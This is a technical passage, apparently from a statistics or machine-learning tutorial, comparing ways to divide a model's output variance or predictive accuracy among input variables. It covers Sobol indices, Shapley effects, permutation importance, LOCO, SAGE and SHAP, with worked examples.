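| Total index of X1 | 67% | 91% | 50% |
| Total index of X2 | 67% | 18% | 100% |
| Shapley share of X1 | 50% | 86% | 25% |
| Shapley share of X2 | 50% | 14% | 75% |

The function is the same in all three columns, but the cases lie in different places. Raising X1 by one unit changes the output by 1 + X2, which averages 1 in the first column, 3 in the second and 0 in the third. The product term's contribution to this average slope belongs to X1's main effect, and only the variation around the average counts as interaction. The interaction has a variance of 1 in every column, but its share of the output variance ranges from 9% to 50%.

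So "a third of this model is interaction" describes the model and a population together. One can't calculate that share from the formula alone, or assume it holds for a population with a different average X2.

The second column also shows that the equal split is a convention. Proportional marginal effects (PME), which extend PMVD to nonlinear models, divide the variance between two variables in the ratio of their total indices. Here the ratio is 10 to 2, so X1 gets 83% and X2 gets 17%. X2, the weaker variable, gets five sixths of the interaction, instead of the half it gets under the Shapley rule. Both rules assign the main effects in the same way, and the function gives no reason to prefer either way of splitting the interaction.

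### Estimating the indices by pick-freeze

For most models nobody can work out the averages by hand. The pick-freeze method estimates the indices from model runs alone. It freezes some variables at their values, picks new values for the rest, and compares the outputs. For d independent variables:

1. Draw two independent samples, A and B, each with N rows and one column per variable.
2. For each variable i, make a hybrid sample by copying A and replacing column i with column i of B.
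3. Run the model on every row of A, B and the d hybrids.
4. For the total index of i, take the difference between the outputs of A and hybrid i in each row. Average the squared differences, halve the result, and divide by the variance of the output.
5. For the first-order index of i, take the covariance between the outputs of B and hybrid i across the rows, and divide by the variance of the output.

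Step 4 works because A and hybrid i have the same values for everything except Xi. In the original example (with mean 0), changing X1 from a1 to b1 changes the output by (b1 − a1)·(1 + a2). The square of this averages 2 × 2 = 4, half of which is 2, and 2 out of 3 is 67%. Step 5 works because B and hybrid i have only Xi in common, so any covariance between their outputs must come from Xi. In the example the covariance is 1, or 33%. (Gao and Zhao base a causal measure on the squared differences in step 4.)

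The method requires N·(d + 2) model runs for N rows and d variables. With ten variables and 1,000 rows, that is 12,000 runs, or more than eight days if each takes a minute. Superset indices for pairs need one more hybrid per pair, with both columns replaced, which adds 45,000 runs. For slow models, analysts therefore often fit a fast approximation to a limited number of runs and apply the method to that. Iooss and Prieur do this with kriging, which interpolates between the runs. The indices then describe the approximation, so their accuracy depends on how well it fits the original model.

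### What dependence breaks

Suppose that f = X1 + X2 and that the two variables, still with mean 0 and variance 1, have a correlation of 0.5. This function has no interaction. But because X1 partly predicts X2, the average output for a given x1 is 1.5·x1, and the procedure above returns main effects of 1.5·x1 and 1.5·x2. For the terms to add up to x1 + x2, the "interaction" has to be −0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2, which is a sum of functions of single variables. The variances of the three terms are 2.25, 2.25 and 0.75, which sum to 5.25, although the variance of the output is 3. Owen and Prieur (2016) give a general version of this example in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*.

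The indices also change meaning. Each variable has a first-order index of 75% and a total index of 25%, so the total index is now the smaller of the two. The total index is the nonlinear counterpart of the drop in R-squared when a variable is removed. Each variable's Shapley share is 50%, but the first-order index is no longer a lower bound for that share, and the total index is no longer an upper bound.

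Pick-freeze also fails, because the hybrid rows may describe impossible cases. Owen and Prieur give the example of a model that predicts a sea turtle's weight from whether it is bearing eggs and whether it is male. If we freeze the first variable for a turtle that is bearing eggs, we can't pick a new value for the second.

One simple way to handle correlated variables is to compute every average as though they were independent. Herren and colleagues note that the ordinary functional ANOVA remains valid with these averages. This is marginal removal, so the result depends on outputs for combinations of values that may never occur. The method also divides the variance the output would have if the variables were independent, rather than its actual variance. For X1 + X2 + X1·X2 with a correlation of 0.5, each term gets 33% of a variance of 3, but the actual variance is 4.25.

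### Hooker's generalized functional ANOVA

The statistician Giles Hooker proposed a more careful repair in 2007, based on earlier work by Charles Stone. His method again writes the function as a sum of terms, one for each set of variables, but each term now only has to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller set of its own variables. The interaction of X1 and X2 must be uncorrelated with any function of X1 alone or X2 alone, while the two main effects may be correlated with each other. For X1 + X2 this correctly gives the main effects x1 and x2 and no interaction.

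When X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.5 in the function X1 + X2 + X1·X2, their squares partly predict their product, because values far from 0 tend to occur together and with the same sign. The generalized decomposition assigns this predictable part to the main effects. The main effect of X1 becomes x1 + 0.4·(x1² − 1), and that of X2 has the same form. The remaining interaction has a variance of 0.45, which is 11% of the output's variance, compared with 33% when the variables are independent.

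*Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur, 2011) defines a term's percentage share as its variance plus its covariances with the other terms, divided by the output variance. These shares add up to 100%. In the example, each main effect has a share of 45%.

The covariances can make a share negative. If the function is linear, the shares are the Hoffman–Pratt products, so X2 again gets −33% when Y = X1 − 0.5·X2 and the correlation is 0.8. Owen and Prieur object that a variable the function doesn't use gets 0%, and so ranks above one it does use.

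In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) discuss a related index that keeps the original terms and uses the covariance of each with the output. For X1 + X2 with a correlation of 0.5, the shares are 75% for each variable and −50% for the pair. The −50% corrects for the overlap between the two variables, but Enouen and Liu object that the same number also has to represent real interactions. In an example from König and colleagues, an interaction and a correlation cancel exactly, so the index for the pair is 0 even though the function contains a strong interaction.

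### When the decomposition exists, and how to compute it

Chastaing and colleagues prove that the generalized decomposition exists and is unique under a condition on the joint distribution. For any split of the variables into two groups, the joint density must be at least some fixed fraction of what it would be if the groups were independent. This rules out impossible combinations, such as those of the turtles. Owen and Prieur point out that even correlated normal variables violate the condition. (With a positive correlation, combinations of a very high X1 and a very low X2 are too rare.)

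In *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023), Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues replace it with two milder conditions. The first is that no group of variables may be an exact function of another. The second, roughly, limits how strongly functions of different groups can be correlated, after setting aside the variables the groups share. Two normal variables meet both conditions unless their correlation is 1 or −1, so the 11% above is well defined. Il Idrissi and colleagues add that the decomposition's uniqueness depends on Hooker's requirement about smaller sets, and that a different requirement could lead to a different decomposition.

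These theorems don't provide a formula for the terms. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) still describes computing them as a difficult and open problem in practice. It estimates the terms with TreeHFD, an algorithm that uses an ensemble of decision trees. But two other papers from 2026 give explicit solutions for large classes of variables.

The first, from *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026), is for variables with a limited number of categories. Two yes/no variables are enough to show the main idea. Suppose a function equals 1/p when the two answers agree and −1/p when they differ, where p is the probability of that combination of answers. Averaging the function weights each combination by p, which cancels the 1/p. For any given answer to the first question, the two answers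 to the second then contribute +1 and −1, which cancel. The function is therefore uncorrelated with anything that depends on one variable alone, as Hooker requires of an interaction, however strongly the variables depend on each other. Building similar functions for every set of variables reduces the decomposition to a system of linear equations.

An ordinary computer can solve the full system for up to about 10,000 combinations of categories, or 13 yes/no variables. The solution is guaranteed to be unique only if every combination can occur. Otherwise, several expansions fit the model equally well, and the paper favors those with low-order terms. This preference is sensible, but it means the size of an interaction can depend partly on which expansion is chosen.

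The second paper, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026), extends the idea to continuous variables. It uses polynomials divided by their variables' density, and the densities cancel in the same way. Each variable must have a bounded range, and the joint density must stay above some positive minimum, so again every combination of values must be possible. The number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of variables. With polynomials up to degree 5, main effects and pairs need 741 coefficients for 8 variables and 81,406 for 81.

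Ferrere and colleagues tested a simple version on boosted trees and neural networks trained on six datasets. Main effects, with pairwise interactions added where needed, accounted for between 85% and 99% of the variance of these models' outputs. The rest may come from interactions of three or more variables, or from estimation error. The paper has no theory yet of how accurate the estimated terms are, so relying on a small interaction share from this method would be premature.

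### Shapley effects

In 2016, Song, Nelson and Staum applied the Shapley value directly to the explained variance v(S) instead of trying to separate the terms. They called the resulting shares Shapley effects. For a linear function these are the LMG shares, and with independent variables they follow Owen's equal split.

Like LMG shares, Shapley effects add up to 100% and are never negative. They also exist for any distribution, provided that the output has a finite variance. Suppose that half of the turtles in a population are male and a quarter are females bearing eggs, and that females with eggs weigh 10 kg more than females without eggs, while males weigh 10 kg less than females without eggs. The egg variable then explains 76% of the variance in weight by itself, and sex explains 82%. Each variable's Shapley effect here is 50% plus half of what remains when the other variable's percentage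 is subtracted from its own, which gives 47% for eggs and 53% for sex. Owen and Prieur admit that comparing two such variables may seem unreasonable, but Shapley effects make the comparison possible.

Another useful property is that replacing a variable by an invertible transformation of it, such as its logarithm, leaves all Shapley effects unchanged.

It can be hard to tell what drives a Shapley effect when a model has both interactions and dependent variables. Owen and Prieur derive the effects for the exponential of a linear function. For exp(2·X1 + X2), where both variables are normal with variance 1, their formula gives X1 a share of 68% when the correlation is 0, 71% when it is 0.5, 68% when it is 0.9 and 53% when it is 0.99. A share of 68% therefore doesn't show whether the variables are independent or strongly correlated. For the linear function 2·X1 + X2, the share falls steadily,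 from 80% at a correlation of 0 to 66% at 0.5 and 53% at 0.9.

Computation is also demanding. To estimate the variance for a set of variables, the analyst has to fix some variables and draw the rest from their distribution given the fixed values, which requires a model of how the variables depend on each other. Song, Nelson and Staum reduce the computation by sampling random orders of entry instead of going through every order. For each intermediate set in an order, their algorithm fixes the values once and makes three draws. With ten variables, that is 27 model runs per order, or 27,000 for 1,000 orders, plus the runs for the overall variance. The errors average out over many orders, but three draws give a very poor estimate for any single set, so Iooss and Prieur note that the same runs can't be used to get accurate Sobol indices. *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (2020)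 presents a faster algorithm that can also estimate Shapley-type effects for interactions.

### The repairs compared

Shapley effects, like LMG, can give an unused variable a positive share, which is disputed, while PME, like PMVD, gives it 0%. With real data, noise in the outcome also makes the estimated total index of even an irrelevant variable positive. Cho and Joseph's method, PRIME, therefore first selects the variables that improve the prediction and then divides the variance among only those. This also saves time, because selecting 5 of 30 variables leaves 32 sets to evaluate in the final step instead of more than a billion. But the shares depend on the selection, and a variable that is narrowly left out gets 0%.

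The table applies the methods to three functions of two correlated normal variables. In the last two columns the correlation is 0.8.

| Method | X1 + X2 + X1·X2, correlation 0.5: share of X2 | Same function: share of the interaction | X1 alone: share of X2 | X1 − 0.5·X2: share of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 65% | – | 64% | 20% |
| Total index | 35% | – | 0% | 20% |
| Functional ANOVA, ignoring the correlation | 33% | 33% | 0% | 20% |
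| Generalized functional ANOVA | 45% | 11% | 0% | −33% |
| Shapley effect | 50% | – | 32% | 20% |
| PME | 50% | – | 0% | 20% |

The generalized functional ANOVA is the only method here that accounts for the correlation and still gives the interaction its own share. It also gives a share of zero to any variable the model does not use. However, one of its shares is negative (−33%). Shapley effects and PME avoid negative shares, but they do not report the interaction separately.

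It helps to report the first-order and total indices alongside the results of any other method. If a variable's total index is larger than its first-order index, interactions outweigh the overlap between variables. If it is smaller, the overlap outweighs the interactions. For X1 + X2 + X1·X2 with a correlation of 0.5, each variable has a first-order index of 65% and a total index of 35%, so overlap outweighs interactions, which cannot be seen from the Shapley effect of 50% alone. Equal indices are harder to interpret because interactions and overlap may both be absent or may cancel.

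## Measuring a variable's share of predictive accuracy

The Sobol indices and Shapley effects above divide the variance of a model's output. Dividing its accuracy requires comparing predictions with outcomes. A loss function scores each error, for example by squaring it. Accuracy is then the amount by which the model's average loss is lower than that of a baseline that predicts the same value for every case. With squared error and the mean as the baseline, this accuracy is R-squared times Var(Y).

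### Permutation importance

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. It works with any fitted model:

1. Calculate the model's average loss, preferably on cases that played no part in fitting it.
2. Shuffle the column of values for variable Xj, so that each case gets the value of a random other case.
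3. Calculate the average loss of the same model on the shuffled data.
4. Subtract the first loss from the second, and average over several shuffles.

In a formula, with X̃j for the shuffled variable and X−j for all the others,

importance of Xj = E[L(Y, f(X̃j, X−j))] − E[L(Y, f(X))].

The method takes little computation because the analyst never refits the model. *Variable Importance Plots* describes how some software can report the ratio of the two losses instead of their difference. If shuffling raises the loss from 1 to 3, the importance is 2 as a difference and 3 as a ratio.

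In *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) give the average increase in squared error from shuffling Xj in a linear model fitted by least squares as 2·bj²·Var(Xj), where bj is the coefficient. Correlations between the variables do not affect this increase. The factor of 2 arises because the shuffled and true values are independent draws, so their difference has twice the variance of a single draw. Replacing every value with the mean would add half as much error.

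Permutation importance scores don't sum to the total accuracy. If Y = X1 + X2, where X1 and X2 are independent with variance 1, a perfect model has an accuracy of 2, but each variable scores 2, so the scores sum to 4. Halving the scores fixes this example but not the general case. When the variables are independent and the predictor is the best possible, half of a variable's permutation importance equals its total Sobol index times the output variance, and total indices sum to more than 100% when there are interactions.

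### Conditional permutation and LOCO

Shuffling a column is meant to break its link with the outcome, but it also breaks its links with the other columns. Hooker and colleagues note that a model that uses both gender and pregnancy then has to make predictions about pregnant men.

Conditional permutation, which Carolin Strobl and colleagues proposed in 2008, preserves these links. It replaces Xj with a value drawn from those that occur with the case's values of the other variables, and otherwise follows the same four steps. The prediction model stays the same, but the analyst also needs a model of how Xj depends on the other variables. The software *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) offers several such models. The simplest assumes all variables are jointly normal, so it is fast but cannot handle categorical variables.

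LOCO (leave one covariate out) avoids drawing values altogether. The analyst refits the model without Xj, using the same learning algorithm, and records the increase in loss:

LOCO of Xj = E[L(Y, f−j(X−j))] − E[L(Y, f(X))],

where f−j is the refitted model. In linear regression this is the drop in R-squared on removal, times Var(Y). It takes one refit per variable, or several if the algorithm has a random element.

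Hooker and colleagues prove that, under squared error, both methods target the average squared difference between the best predictions with and without Xj. Strictly speaking, conditional permutation gives twice that amount, because the redrawn value adds noise, whereas a refitted model predicts the average.

Neither set of scores sums to the total. The LOCO scores can add up to less than the total when variables are correlated and to more than the total when they interact. For example, if the outcome is the product of two coin flips coded as ±1, each flip has a LOCO score of 100%, so the scores sum to 200%.

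### SAGE

SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), published by Covert, Lundberg and Lee in 2020, does give scores that sum to the total. It keeps the fitted model and defines the value of a set of variables as

v(S) = E[L(Y, f∅)] − E[L(Y, fS(XS))].

Here fS is the model's output averaged over the variables outside S, and f∅ is the average of all outputs. The averaging for fS can be marginal, taking the outside variables' values from the whole dataset, or conditional, taking only values consistent with those of the variables in S. SAGE then applies the Shapley formula to v.

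With conditional averaging, squared error and the best possible predictor, v(S) is the explained variance defined earlier, and the SAGE values are Shapley effects. Marginal SAGE gives different values even for a linear model. When Y = X1 − 0.5·X2 and the correlation between X1 and X2 is 0.8, conditional SAGE gives shares of 80% and 20%, as LMG does, while marginal SAGE gives 133% and −33%, as the Hoffman–Pratt product does. Shares can be negative because a fixed model with one input averaged out can predict worse than the baseline. In this example, averaging out X1 leaves a prediction of −0.5·X2, although Y rises with X2. Anyone who reports shares as "Shapley values" should therefore also state how they removed the variables.

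SAGE is slow to compute because it requires many evaluations of v. Burk and colleagues estimate the values from random orders of the variables, adding one variable at a time and evaluating v after each addition. With ten variables, 1,000 orders require 10,001 evaluations, and each evaluation averages the model's output over many draws.

Tree models allow a shortcut. The software in *qshap* (2026) uses the structure of the fitted trees to compute an exact Shapley division of R-squared for boosted trees, which add up many small trees. In its housing example, with 20,640 cases, it divides an R-squared of 0.7646 among nine variables. Median income gets 0.466, or 61% of the explained variance, followed by closeness to the ocean (15%), longitude (9%) and latitude (8%).

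### Impurity importance

Tree models also come with an importance measure of their own, which removes nothing. A regression tree splits its training cases into two groups at some value of one variable, then splits each group again, and predicts the mean outcome of the final group. Each split reduces the spread of outcomes within groups. For a split of n cases into groups of nL and nR, out of N cases in total, the reduction is

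(n/N)·Var − (nL/N)·VarL − (nR/N)·VarR,

where the three variances are those of the outcome before the split and in the two new groups. The impurity importance of a variable is the sum of the reductions from all splits that use it.

For a single tree, the scores add up exactly to the variance the tree explains in its training data. With many trees, software usually averages the scores and rescales them to sum to 100%, so the published percentages no longer show how accurate the model is.

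Impurity importance is biased towards variables with many possible split points, as Hooker and colleagues note. In race data, a tree can split on bib number between any two runners, and some of these splits will reduce the training variance by luck, whereas it can split on sex in only one way. The shares also depend on the order of the splits. When the outcome is the product of two coin flips, W1 and W2, a first split on W1 does not reduce the variance. The splits on W2 below it then remove all the variance, so W1 gets 0% and W2 gets 100%. A tree that splits on W2 first makes the same predictions but gives the opposite shares.

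### Two identical variables

The copy example, with Y = X1 and X2 identical to X1, shows how much the scores from these methods can differ. The table gives the scores for three linear models, in units of Var(Y), with the score of X1 first in each cell. All three models predict Y perfectly in every case that can occur.

| Method | Model refitted? | Scores sum to the total? | X1 | ½·X1 + ½·X2 | 3·X1 − 2·X2 |
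|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | No | No | 2 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 18 and 8 |
| Conditional permutation | No | No | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| LOCO | Yes | No | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Marginal SAGE | No | Yes | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 3 and −2 |
| Conditional SAGE | No | Yes | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The permutation scores are twice the squared weights. In the middle model they sum to 1, the total accuracy, by coincidence.

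LOCO gives each variable a score of zero because the other can replace it. An analyst who therefore drops both loses all the accuracy. Hooker and colleagues recommend removing correlated variables in pairs as well as one at a time, and here the pair has a LOCO score of 1.

The methods with marginal removal give a different answer for each of the three models, although no data could show which model is right. All three have the same squared error, so least squares doesn't determine which one is fitted. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, would give the model with equal weights. A single tree would split on one of the two variables, perhaps the one in the first column of the data, and that variable would get all the impurity importance.

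A variable can even get a high score when it is unrelated to the outcome. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Y is independent of X1, X2 is again a copy of X1, all three have variance 1, and the model is X1 − X2. On unshuffled data the model always predicts 0, the best possible prediction. Shuffling X1 raises the error from 1 to 3, so X1 has a permutation importance of 2.

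Ewald and colleagues fitted a linear model with interactions to simulated data in which X1 and a near-copy of it, X2, had nothing to do with the outcome. The model had a test R-squared of 0.997, but it contained the term 0.36·X1 − 0.36·X2, so permutation importance rated both variables as relevant.

### How permutation forces a model to extrapolate

Variables are rarely exact copies of each other, but they are often strongly correlated. Hooker and colleagues simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten variables plus a little noise. Five variables had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. In some simulations, X1 and X2, which both had a weight of 1, had a correlation of about 0.9. The variables were otherwise independent. The researchers fitted random forests, small neural networks and linear models to 2,000 cases, ranked the variables by permutation importance,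 and averaged the ranks over 50 simulations.

When all variables were independent, the three kinds of model produced the same, correct ranking. With the correlation, the linear models still ranked the variables correctly, but the random forests and neural networks ranked X1 and X2 above the other three variables with a weight of 1, and often above the variable with a weight of 1.2.

More data helped only when the correlation was weak. In a second experiment, X1 and X2 had weights of 0.8, which should have given them an average rank of 4, counting from the least important. With strong correlation, their rank fell as the sample grew from 100 to 5,000 cases but never dropped below 5.

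To explain these results, Hooker and colleagues used a smaller example, in which Y is X1 plus noise and X2 is irrelevant but strongly correlated with X1. On a plot of X1 against X2, the data lie along the diagonal. Shuffling X2 scatters the cases over the whole square, including two corners where the forest had hardly any training data. A tree's prediction in one of these corners is the average of the training cases whose region extends into it. In some trees those cases are close to the corner in X1, and in others they are close in X2. The forest averages its trees, so its predictions in the corners depend on both variables, and X2 appears important. Neural networks have a different problem in the corners, where their predictions vary widely from one fitted network to the next.

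So the exaggeration requires both correlated variables and a flexible model. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, an earlier version of the paper, Hooker and Mentch (2019) stress that permutation does not over-emphasize correlated variables when applied to the true function.

Conditional permutation, LOCO and two other methods that refit the model agreed on the ranking in all three kinds of model. They ranked X1 and X2 lower when the two were correlated, as expected, because their scores measure only the contribution that other variables can't replace. The choice of method also affected the ranking for real data on hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation importance but low when the researchers shuffled it and then refitted the forest. An analyst using the first ranking to select variables might have kept temperature and dropped the year.

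Even with refitting, shuffling can make redundant variables seem to improve predictions. In another simulation, Hooker and colleagues added variables that were correlated with the original ten but carried no further information about the outcome. They tested whether these variables improved the predictions by comparing the forest with one refitted after shuffling the added variables. The test's false positive rate should have been about 5%, but in many settings it was far higher. When they used conditional draws instead of shuffled values, the rate was close to 5%. They therefore regard drawing conditionally and then refitting as the gold standard.

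### True to the model or true to the data

In 2020, Chen and colleagues asked whether an explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". Marginal removal suits explanations meant to be true to the model, while conditional removal suits those meant to be true to the data. This matches the earlier distinction between a variable's importance to a given model and its importance to the prediction task.

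König and colleagues use only conditional removal because they want to learn about relationships in the data and consider marginal removal unsuitable for that. But a bank might want to know whether its credit model uses applicants' postcodes. Conditional SAGE may give the postcode a share even if the model doesn't use it, because postcode is correlated with income. Marginal removal correctly gives an unused variable a share of zero.

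Hooker and colleagues accept this use, which they call a "model audit". They criticize analysts who read the scores as estimates of importance in the true relationship. They add that for a known linear function, permutation importance matches the usual interpretation of a coefficient as the effect of changing one variable while holding the others fixed.

Marginal removal can also mislead auditors. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that changing a model only on inputs that never occur can distort explanations, including SHAP values (Shapley shares of single predictions). Whether to use marginal removal should depend on whether the model will ever receive the combinations that shuffling creates. If somebody can change X1 without changing X2, the model 3·X1 − 2·X2 is dangerous, and its score of 18 is a useful warning, but if X1 and X2 always move together, it is as good as the other two models.

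Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, argue that most existing measures target the same quantity under squared error, and that correlation between variables biases this quantity when the aim is interpretation. Conditional scores treat a correlated variable as redundant, which is reasonable for choosing which variables to keep. It is less reasonable for explaining a model, because two variables that each predict the outcome perfectly can both score zero.

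Burk and colleagues distinguish a variable's importance to one fitted model, to the learning algorithm that produced the model, and to the true relationship between the variables and the outcome. LOCO requires refitting the model, so it can't measure importance to a single fitted model. To approximate the true relationship, they recommend using the most accurate model available, which may combine several types of model.

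### Which association a score can reveal

Ewald and colleagues ask what an analyst may conclude when a score is not zero. In their example, a doctor who has measured several biomarkers may want to know which ones are associated with a disease, or whether a particular one is still needed when all the others are available. A single score can't be used to answer both questions. In the product of coin flips, each variable is needed but isn't associated with the outcome on its own, while in the copy example each is associated with the outcome but isn't needed when the other is available.

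| A score other than zero | Shows an association with the outcome | Provided that |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | on its own | the variable is independent of the others among cases with the same outcome |
| Accuracy of a model with this variable alone | on its own | the model is the best possible |
| Conditional permutation | given all other variables | (no condition) |
| LOCO | given all other variables | both models are the best possible |
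| Conditional SAGE value | given at least one set of other variables | the model is the best possible |
| Marginal SAGE value | no general rule | – |

The condition for permutation importance requires more than independence between the variables. In the coin-flip example, W1 and W2 are independent, but the condition fails because W1 determines W2 among cases with the same Y. Shuffling W1 ruins the predictions, even though W1 alone doesn't help predict Y.

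Conditional permutation places no conditions on the prediction model, but it requires correct conditional draws. If the second model estimates the dependence incorrectly, some of the problems of ordinary shuffling return.

A score of zero is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on the loss. Under squared error, the best possible model predicts the average outcome given the variables, so a variable that affects only the outcome's spread scores zero. Under cross-entropy, which evaluates the whole predicted distribution, a LOCO score of zero from the best possible models does show that the variable adds no information beyond what the others provide.

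In Ewald and colleagues' simulation, the outcome was X4 + X5 + X4·X5 plus noise, and X4 was a slightly noisy copy of X3. Models fitted to one variable at a time correctly showed that X3, X4 and X5 were each associated with the outcome. Permutation importance missed X3, presumably because the fitted models relied on X4. LOCO and conditional permutation singled out X5, which Ewald and colleagues describe as the only variable associated with the outcome given all the others. Strictly, X4 is also associated with the outcome given the others, because the noise that distinguishes it from X3 affects the outcome, but its LOCO score is only about 1% of X5's.

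### XPER and the Euler decomposition

Two newer methods divide the accuracy of a fixed model into parts that sum to the total. XPER, short for "explainable performance", applies the Shapley value to any performance measure, including those that are not average losses. One such measure is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case (such as a loan that defaults) above a random negative one. For a model with an AUC of 0.7, XPER starts from 0.5, the value when the inputs are unrelated to the outcome, and divides the remaining 0.2 among the variables.

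Like marginal SAGE, XPER draws values for the missing variables independently of the others, but it averages the performance measure instead of the predictions. This changes the total that the percentages divide up. If the measure is R-squared and the model is perfect, the starting point is −1, the R-squared of the same model when its inputs are unrelated to the outcome, so the contributions sum to 2 rather than 1.

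The Euler decomposition, which Hentschel (2026) presents in *Feature Importance for Predictive Accuracy*, needs no removal at all. Suppose that the prediction is a sum of components, f = f1 + … + fp, such as the terms of a linear regression, each with mean 0. Measured from the mean outcome, the accuracy under squared error is

Var(Y) − Var(Y − f) = 2·Cov(Y, f) − Var(f).

Both terms on the right split into one part per component. With e = Y − f for the error, the contribution of component j is

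Cj = 2·Cov(Y, fj) − Cov(f, fj) = Cov(Y, fj) + Cov(e, fj).

A component's contribution increases with its covariance with the outcome and with the full model's residuals. In the earlier example of a model overfitted to bib numbers, if the bib-number component is unrelated to the outcome and the other components on new data, its contribution is minus its variance.

For least squares on the training data, the errors are uncorrelated with every component, so the contributions equal the Hoffman–Pratt products. On new data, the contributions and the products differ. Hentschel simulated regressions with five correlated variables, using 500 cases for fitting and 500 for evaluation. The largest gap between the two sets of shares was typically 1.5 percentage points when R-squared was 0.60 and 59 points when it was 0.02, because small errors have a large effect on the shares when total accuracy is low.

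With squared error and an additive model, the Euler contributions equal a Shapley division that keeps the model fixed. Marginal SAGE estimates this division by sampling. Hentschel compared the Euler shares with other measures in a ridge regression of house prices in Ames, Iowa. The Euler shares had a correlation of 0.99 with those from SAGE, 0.93 with permutation importance and 0.78 with SHAP. The Euler decomposition took 0.003 seconds, and SAGE took 280 seconds even on a reduced sample.

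Hentschel's method gives the same results as marginal SAGE here, so it has the same problem with correlated variables, although Hentschel presents its use of only real cases as an advantage over methods that invent inputs. If X1 and X2 are identical, their contributions to the model 3·X1 − 2·X2 are 300% and −200%. In Hentschel's simulations with an R-squared of 0.30, 3% of the contributions were negative when the variables were uncorrelated, and 20% were negative when neighbouring variables had a correlation of 0.9. The sum of the contributions of correlated variables is more stable. For the two identical variables, it is 100% under any of the three models.

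For yes/no outcomes, Hentschel measures accuracy by log loss, a form of cross-entropy, and splits the model's score, the logarithm of the predicted odds, into components. The score moves in a straight line from its baseline to its final value. Each component's contribution is the component times the average gap between the outcome and the predicted probability along that line, averaged over all cases. In a model of who earns more than $50,000, these shares had a correlation of 0.96 with those from SAGE but differed visibly for several variables.

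This method has difficulty with interactions because it treats a term such as X1·X2 as a separate component and doesn't divide its contribution between the two variables. *Feature Importance for Model Fit* (Hentschel, 2026) extends the decomposition to the inputs of nonlinear models by adding up small changes in fit along a path from a baseline to each case's actual values. For the product of two coin flips, a straight path from 0 gives each variable 50%, as the Shapley value does. But the path again includes inputs that never occur, such as a coin flip with a value of 0.5.

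## From explanations of single predictions to overall percentages

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), introduced by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee in 2017, starts from a single prediction rather than a model's accuracy across all cases. It assigns each variable a share of the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. Analysts then combine the results from many cases into one percentage per variable. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg write in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) that scientists use SHAP far more than any other method of explaining models.

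### How SHAP divides one prediction

For a particular case, the value of a set S is the model's average output when the variables in S keep that case's values and the others vary as they do in the data. With no variables in S this is the average prediction, and with all of them it is the prediction for the case. The Shapley formula then gives each variable its SHAP value. (This is marginal removal, which most software uses. Conditional removal is also possible.)

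In the earlier example, f = X1 + X2 + X1·X2, where X1 and X2 are independent with mean 0, so the average prediction is 0. For a case with X1 = 1 and X2 = 2, the prediction is 5. The average prediction is 1 if only X1 is known and 2 if only X2 is known. X1 therefore adds 1 if it is included first and 5 − 2 = 3 if it is included second, and its SHAP value is the average, 2. X2 adds 2 or 4, so its SHAP value is 3. These values are 40% and 60% of the prediction.

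If X2 is −2 instead, the prediction is −3. X1 adds 1 if it enters first and −3 − (−2) = −1 if it enters second, so its SHAP value is 0, and X2 gets all of the −3. But the model still uses X1 here, since raising X1 by one unit would lower the output by 1. In the first case, the same change would raise the output by 3.

As with LMG, there are soon too many sets to evaluate them all. The usual software therefore evaluates only some of them, starting with the smallest and largest, and estimates the SHAP values by weighted linear regression. This works well when high-order interactions are weak. In an example with six variables, Herren and colleagues show that the empty set, the full set and the sets with one or five variables are enough to give exact results if the model has only main effects and pairwise interactions.

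### The link to functional ANOVA

The 0 for X1 comes from two parts that cancel. In the second case X1 has a main effect of 1, while the interaction is 1 × (−2) = −2, and X1 gets half of it. Herren and colleagues give the general rule for independent variables:

SHAP value of Xi = Σ f_S / |S|, where the sum runs over all sets S that contain Xi.

Here f_S is the functional ANOVA term for S, evaluated at the case being explained. This is the same equal split that Owen found for variances, except that the terms can have opposite signs and cancel, while variances are never negative.

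When the variables are dependent, the result also depends on the type of removal. Suppose X1 and X2 are normal with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, which raises the average prediction to 0.5. For the case (1, 2), 4.5 is left to divide:

| | SHAP value of X1 | SHAP value of X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent variables | 2 | 3 |
| Correlation 0.5, marginal removal | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| Correlation 0.5, conditional removal | 0.75 | 3.75 |

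Under conditional removal, we already expect X1 to be 1 when we know that X2 = 2. The actual value is also 1, so X1 adds nothing when it enters second.

Herren and colleagues point out that when variables are dependent, one can still write a conditional SHAP value as an equal split of terms, but the terms are no longer functional ANOVA effects. For X1 + X2, they include the spurious "interaction" from the earlier example. The position is better with marginal removal, because Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, prove that for any distribution exactly one decomposition of the model satisfies a condition they specify, and that SHAP splits its terms equally. However, these terms may be correlated.

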